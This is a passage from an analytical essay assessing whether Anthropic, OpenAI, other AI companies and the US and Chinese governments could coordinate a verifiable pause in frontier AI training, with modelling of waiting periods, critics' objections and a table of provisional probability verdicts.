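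Amodei expects a better response from rivals, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A company adopts a responsible practice, the practice attracts talented recruits, and competitors copy it to keep up. There is some support for this. In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators nearly the access that employees have, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it (ANI, September 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). However, thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full access. Evaluators also cost far less than a six-month delay, which no competitor has publicly matched.

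The company that waits would fill some of the gap itself. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put Amodei's proposed waiting period into the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by only 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting delays ASI by about 2.6 days in the shorter case and 2.1 in the longer. Even at 2.1, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days, almost twice the longest that Amodei proposes. These figures depend on a model of events that nobody has seen, but the mechanism is plausible.

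The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a short wait is close to useless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where it is sensible to stop the car. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. Waiting fourteen days for each generation would add 84 days.

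### Waiting together

An industry-wide hold fails if any one developer refuses. If five American companies decided independently and each had a 0.7 probability of joining, the chance that all five joined would be 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. But their decisions would depend on one another, because a company that would never wait alone might wait if it knew the others were waiting too. Everyone racing and everyone waiting could both be stable, which is what Levy has in mind when he allows a historian to switch from one equilibrium to another. On this view a hold is still possible despite competition, but it depends on assurance, so the companies need some way to see what the others are doing.

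The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes Anthropic's call in June for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow development. For a pause to hold, the leading companies would have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed. OpenAI gives the same reason for wanting shared standards, because a company that slows down alone can't tell whether its rivals are slowing too.

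Neither company has a working check. OpenAI proposes limiting how capable AI may become relative to people and requiring proof of safeguards at each threshold. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Limits that each company measures in its own way won't reassure the others much.

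Governments could supply the assurance. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it (*'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, NDTV Profit, September 2026). Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a dialogue on superintelligence (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, September 2026). The channel helps after an accident, but it gives neither side a way to check whether the other is training a model.

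The US government has more power over AI developers than it is using. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order concerned access rather than training, but it is smoking-gun evidence that the government can restrict a leading developer at short notice. Amodei's proposed law would go further and let public authorities block the training or deployment of a model that fails safety standards.

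### Those who won't slow down

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, doesn't think the industry has to slow down together. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026) reports him saying that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the hypothesis that single companies can still hold something back, since it adds a third company to the list. It doesn't show that separate decisions are enough, because delaying a launch doesn't necessarily slow training, and separate decisions fall short on the redirecting test.

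Trump's stated reason is that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Axios, September 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). Two weeks later he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). If he means it, the person with the most power to slow American companies does not intend to use that power.

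Some objections concern who would control a pause. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect them from newcomers. Others doubt that the companies are sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) notes that a pause would suit a company whose revenue continued while its competitors stood still. These are fair reasons to discount what Anthropic says about itself, and the numbers above already include that discount. They matter less to the argument that waiting works only if everyone waits, which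 would be true whoever made it.

Amodei also rejects a full pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that he believes it can be built safely. The first reason applies to a pause that leaves out China, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would support one that included everybody. His answer would matter to the test, because a coalition can't choose a pause that even its most willing member doesn't want.

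### Provisional verdicts

The verdicts below apply to 3 December 2026 and use a threshold of better than even odds. The last column lists what would overturn each one.

| Actor | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for some weeks | Open, since it is waiting now | Evidence that it never moved the date |
| Anthropic, for six months alone | Probably closed | It keeps waiting after a rival has clearly overtaken it |
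| OpenAI, for some weeks | Open, since it has paused twice | It trains through another serious incident |
| OpenAI, for six months alone | Probably closed, on thinner evidence | It sets a numerical limit and stops when it reaches it |
| The leading companies together, for a year | Closed without outside help | Google, Meta and xAI join a hold that outsiders can check |
| The President and Congress | Open, but unlikely to be used soon | A law that lets authorities halt training, or a court ruling that they can't |
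| The United States and China together | Not yet open | An agreement on how to verify each other's training |

The President's row shows the difference between avoidability and inevitability most clearly. He and Congress could probably impose a hold on American companies, but an inevitability curve would give a low chance that they will. Congress may change first. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that Democrats take control of it in January, and Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions are growing.

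The estimate in Anthropic's row can be tested within weeks, because Amodei has said the company will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Suppose it extends the delay to April, and the chance of that is 0.5 if Anthropic is a company that would wait six months and 0.15 if it isn't. The probability that it would wait six months then rises from 0.21 to about 0.47. If it instead starts pretraining while its evaluators report that it has missed its own standard, and the chance of that is 0.05 if it would wait six months and 0.5 if it wouldn't, the probability falls from 0.21 to about 0.03.

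If Anthropic starts pretraining on time and says it is satisfied with its weight security and alignment, the estimate should barely move, because both hypotheses predict that. An outsider could learn more only if Anthropic wrote down now what its weight security and alignment must achieve before pretraining begins, and gave the list to someone else to check. METR could be that checker, since Anthropic agreed in October to let it evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices.
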